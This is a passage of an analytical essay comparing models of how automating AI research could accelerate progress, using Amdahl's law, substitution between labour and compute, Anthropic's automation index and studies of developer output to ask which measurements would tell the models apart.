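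A fixed generation time still allows extremely fast growth. Ord gives the example of progress proportional to the square of capability. Capability would reach infinity in finite time if feedback were instantaneous, but with fixed steps it grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Capability's doubling time can shrink towards zero even though the steps never get shorter. His argument is a good reason to distrust a model's infinite values, but it gives little reason to think capability couldn't get very high within a year or two. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinities literally.

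The laboratory avoids the problem more crudely. Its AI supplies 30 times human labour on every task and never improves on that, so if nobody moves, the acceleration eventually stops and effective compute grows by a steady 15.5 powers of ten a year. That rate is absurdly high because the example has no diminishing returns.

Tadepalli tries to determine whether a real acceleration would continue at a company with a fixed staff and fixed chips. For it to continue, AI must keep taking over the remaining human tasks and keep getting more work out of each chip, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. People become the bottleneck if the share of automated tasks stops rising, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if efficiency stops rising.

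Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates the return at 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. These estimates are uncertain enough that either condition could fail, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would make such an acceleration less likely.

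Even when growth accelerates, the change may not look abrupt. In Tadepalli's equations, the long-run acceleration depends on how far the lower return exceeds 1. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research, after the discount for duplicated work, raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5%. That meets the paper's definition of a "software intelligence explosion", but on a plot covering a few doublings it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

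### Why the four models look different

In *GATE*, automation speeds up software research only weakly, because AI affects research through spending. Suppose the laboratory's research budget grew in proportion to its output under Amdahl's law, and software responded to it with *GATE*'s default exponent of 0.14. The multiplier would reach only 1.6 at full automation, and the crossing would take 3.8 years instead of 2.5.

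The transition in *GATE* can still be short, because the planner can speed up the hardware half of progress by buying more chips. The model's research feedback is gradual, but its economic output can rise steeply.

In Davidson's model, effective compute, the automated share and research input all change continuously, but each speeds up the others. AI's help makes his best-guess takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, compared with 2.2 times in the laboratory with free reassignment. The figures are close partly by luck, given how much the laboratory leaves out, but they show that moderate help early on and strong help later can produce a speedup of this size without a sudden jump.

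Some forecasters also directly adjust the time from full coding automation to AI that matches top experts. Halstead sets a six-month minimum in some simulations. In others, he caps the time at two, five or ten years because the AI Futures Model leaves out the automation of chip production. These limits change how long the transition lasts but not the model's rule for turning automation into a speedup.

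The smooth acceleration in the *AI 2027* supplement comes from the exponential curves that Kokotajlo and Lifland draw between their milestones. Because faster research also brings the next unit of progress sooner, a curve that is exponential in progress becomes a hyperbola in calendar time. For the first gap, from a multiplier of 5 to one of 25, it is:

M(t) = 5 / (1 − 2.01 · t), with t in years

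If this curve continued past the end of the gap, it would reach infinity after half a year. Instead, a new curve takes over when the multiplier reaches 25, the milestone for a superhuman AI researcher, and the next gap would take humans alone much longer to cross. The multiplier is growing fast enough to double in 25 days just before that milestone, but in 12 weeks just after it. This bend comes from where the supplement places the milestone, and nothing in the supplement suggests that AI research would lose momentum on the day such a researcher arrives.

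Other curves would also fit the supplement's two estimates of the multiplier, 5 and 25. The first gap takes 0.40 years with the exponential curve, 0.32 years if the multiplier rises linearly with progress, and 0.80 years if it stays at 5 and then jumps to 25. The supplement's smooth rise is therefore not evidence that the real acceleration would be smooth.

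## What measurements in AI companies say about the conversion

A conversion rule uses the share of research that is automated to predict a progress multiplier, so testing one requires both numbers from the same laboratory at the same time. Anthropic has come closest to publishing them. According to its R&D Automation Index for August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

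In July, Anthropic had similarly concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. A system card is a document on a model's abilities and risks.

### Why "leads" is not an automated share

Mint reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate the work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. "Leads" is level 4. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work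 is risky.

In the takeoff models, an automated task needs no human labour. A task that Claude leads still needs someone to write the instruction, supervise and do whatever Claude leaves unfinished. If q is the fraction of the old working time that people still spend on such tasks, and the AI's own working time is negligible, Amdahl's law becomes:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f · q)

With f at 26%, the speedup is 1.35 if supervising the automated work takes no time, 1.26 if it takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, and 1.15 if it takes half.

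The index also leaves out time saved on work that Claude doesn't lead. Claude leads 26% of all the work and leads or collaborates on more than 90%, so it collaborates on at least 64%. Suppose people need 20% of the old time where Claude leads, 70% where it collaborates, and all of it on the remaining 10%. The overall speedup is then 1.67, and almost half of the time saved comes from work that Claude doesn't lead.

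The weights may also cause a problem if Anthropic based them on current staff time instead of staff time before automation. The index would then understate the share of time that the automated work used to take. Work that now takes a fifth of its former time and fills 26% of the week would have filled 64% of the old week, assuming nothing else has become faster.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This count measures how many copies are running, but not how quickly each one finishes a task, which is needed to estimate the speed term, or how much they duplicate each other's work, which is needed to estimate the parallelization exponent.

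### What a share of 26% predicts

Even if 26% were a true automated share, it would not be enough to tell the rules apart. The table applies this share to the imaginary laboratory, where AI supplies 30 times the labour on each automated task and one project runs at a time. The table also includes two of the published models, with unlimited AI labour and unchanged experiment compute.

| Rule | Progress multiplier at 26% |
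|---|---|
| Nobody moves (Amdahl's law) | 1.3 |
| Everyone moves | 1.8 |
| Nobody moves, λ = 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Everyone moves, λ = 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Davidson's equations, leaving out the fixed share for experiments | 1.8 |
| AI Futures Model, with 26% of coding automated | 1.1 |

These multipliers are all below 2, so they are consistent with Anthropic's judgement. A true share of 90% would be harder to reconcile with that judgement, because the four laboratory rules would then give multipliers between 2.3 and 25. Either the 90% is mostly assistance rather than automation, or something outside these rules, such as a shortage of chips, is holding research back.

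Anthropic's judgement is hard to check. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It cited the sample size, the broad questions, the way Anthropic framed them and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

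Kwa (2026) reaches a higher figure from the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic. Assuming that the code is as good per line as before 2025 and no more verbose, he finds in every standard economic model he tries that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

His result and Anthropic's could both be correct, because a researcher's output can rise by more than the speed of progress does. With the exponents of 0.10 to 0.35 in METR's simplified model, doubling research labour makes software improve only 1.07 to 1.27 times as fast. If both results are correct, the difference between them would be evidence of strong diminishing returns to labour. It could also mean that much of the extra code is less valuable than the old code.

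### From more code to more finished work

Ordinary software companies provide better data on both automation and output, although they don't do AI research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which is normally reviewed before it is merged into the main version.

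The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. For the 564 developers with at least three active months, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This separates the effect of AI from fixed differences between developers, which matters because early adopters were already far more productive than the rest.

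Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After removing changes that affected the whole company, the preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from no effect. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

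Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Under Amdahl's law, if AI were infinitely fast, automating only 52% of the work would produce a gain of 2.09, and automating 32% would produce 1.46. The AI-authored share therefore overstates how much of the work AI had automated. People still had to decide what to build and get the changes approved.

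Approving pull requests became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

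The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic met the same constraint when Claude began to write more of the company's code, and called it a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The company that He and colleagues studied responded by moving part of the review to AI and letting people check less. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although these measures can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks and does not allow for this kind of adjustment, so a bottleneck measured early in a rollout may be a poor guide to later output.

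The number of changes also rose, but average review time increased by about 12% when a developer adopted AI. The company therefore resembles the imaginary laboratory with many projects under way. When an AI research project needs one result before the next experiment can start, the longer wait could matter more than the extra changes.

Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. If output were proportional to a power of spending, the exponent would be 0.18. The comparison is rough, since the models improved and developers also used another tool, but it shows that a count of AI labour can greatly overstate its effect.

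The gain also varied with the age of the repository. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. The AI Futures Model uses a single number for the automated share of coding, which would hide this difference.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a wider gap between coding and finished products, with AI raising coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speedup in coding would produce 1.3 times the output if coding were 36% of the work behind a release. This comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and a release can contain more than it used to.

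Both studies support the rule that a large gain in one task produces a smaller gain in the whole, but neither can establish how much smaller it is in AI research. Developers can finish a pull request or a release without a large experiment, whereas testing a new training method usually requires chips that other work also needs. The studies also count output without measuring its value, so they cannot detect improvements in research taste, which cause most of the later acceleration in the AI Futures Model.

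### Can research labour replace experiment compute?

If researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, automating their work could speed up progress a great deal. If they can't, chips limit the gain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the idea that a company buys more of whatever becomes cheaper, to the extent that it can substitute one input for the other:

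ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute and companies responded with 20% more compute per person, σ would be about 2. Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

Their other specification assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. It replaces research compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a company can afford:

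number of experiments = constant · research compute / training compute

The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

The two results differ because they define the price of an experiment differently. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies used far more computing power per person, so it looks as if they were substituting it for labor. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the leading model, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that people could not replace those experiments.

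If labour and compute start with equal weight and AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 4.6-fold with a σ of 2.58 and does not rise with a σ of 0. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87, gives a 2.9-fold increase. These figures are before any parallelization discount.

The data are too weak to choose between these values. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and inferred some wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They had no history of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

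This assumption especially damages the lower estimate, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance. Training compute is also on both sides of the equation, as a control and as part of the figure for research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

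Other work assumes a value for σ instead of estimating it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which covers technology in general, sets σ to 1 and gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in US data. Ten times the labour then raises research effort fivefold. If the exponent were instead one-third, the share of salaries in the cost of training AI models, the increase would be only 2.2-fold. Labour's share of spending can be used to estimate the effect of a small change in labour, but using it for a tenfold change assumes that labour can replace other inputs as easily as a σ of 1 implies, which is disputed.

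### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the automated share altogether. They ask how much more productive research becomes for each point that AI gains on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and whether the gain is large enough for progress to keep accelerating with fixed staff and chips. Their condition has three factors:

feedback strength = return to research · gain in research effort per index point · index points per unit of algorithmic progress

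Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5, the number of index points a model gains when its effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each index point must add more than about 15% to research effort. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

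To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and assume that AI gave engineers no help in February 2025. Claude gained 16 points over the period they consider, so they estimate a productivity gain of about 9% per point and a feedback strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold for self-sustaining feedback, research productivity would have had to grow roughly 12-fold over those 16 points. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining.

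That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across the whole process of building a model, grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return and raise the threshold.

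The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest gain per point could be higher. Under the conversion rules, the gain per point rises as AI's share of research tasks grows. With unlimited AI labour, one project at a time and nobody reassigned, a 15% gain requires AI to take over about 9.7 more percentage points of tasks when its share is 26%, but only 1.3 points when its share is 90%. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, these figures fall to about 5 and 0.7 points. Weak feedback measured when AI's share is low therefore doesn't rule out strong feedback later.

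A burst of progress on easily tested algorithms might also raise the measured multiplier for a while and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing power instead of working hours. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its performance.

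### Which measurements would separate the rules

Staff estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic have differed by more than a factor of two, so a measured multiplier could probably distinguish only between rules whose results differ by at least that much. The imaginary laboratory shows when they differ that much. Unless stated otherwise, it again runs one project at a time, with AI working at 30 times human speed.

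| Assumptions compared | Automated share at which the multipliers differ twofold |
|---|---|
| All displaced researchers move, or none do | 52% |
| λ of 0.4, or no discount for parallel work (nobody moves) | 71% |
| AI at 30 times human speed, or infinitely fast (everyone moves) | 83% |
| AI at 30 times human speed, or infinitely fast (nobody moves) | 97% |

A laboratory that had truly automated half its research could therefore begin to test reassignment, but not the assumption that AI is infinitely fast. The multiplier alone would still be ambiguous, because at a share of 80%, a multiplier of 3 fits both a laboratory where everyone moves and λ is 0.4 and one where nobody moves and λ is 0.73. Someone would have to measure λ or track whether staff move separately from the multiplier.

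A company could make both measurements before automation reaches those levels. It could record how researchers spent their time before and after AI took over a task, which would show whether they moved to the remaining work and how productive they were there. It could also give AI help to some teams and not others, with equal chips, and compare how many results they produced and how long each one took. If it counted only results, it couldn't tell faster research from more projects running at once.

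Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers by what factor their progress would increase with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Labour and compute are complements if the product of the first two answers is less than the third, and substitutes if it is more. If managers answered 1.3, 1.3 and 1.9, for example, the product would be 1.69, so the two would be complements, each holding back the other. Such answers would still be guesses about hypothetical changes, like the answers to the surveys behind *AI 2027*.

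Companies publish little of the data these tests need. Anthropic's figures on computing power separate only safety work from everything else. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. The conversion rules need separate figures for running experiments and running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI researchers. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

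Giving outsiders access solves only part of this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw Anthropic's confidential evidence. The company let them share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.
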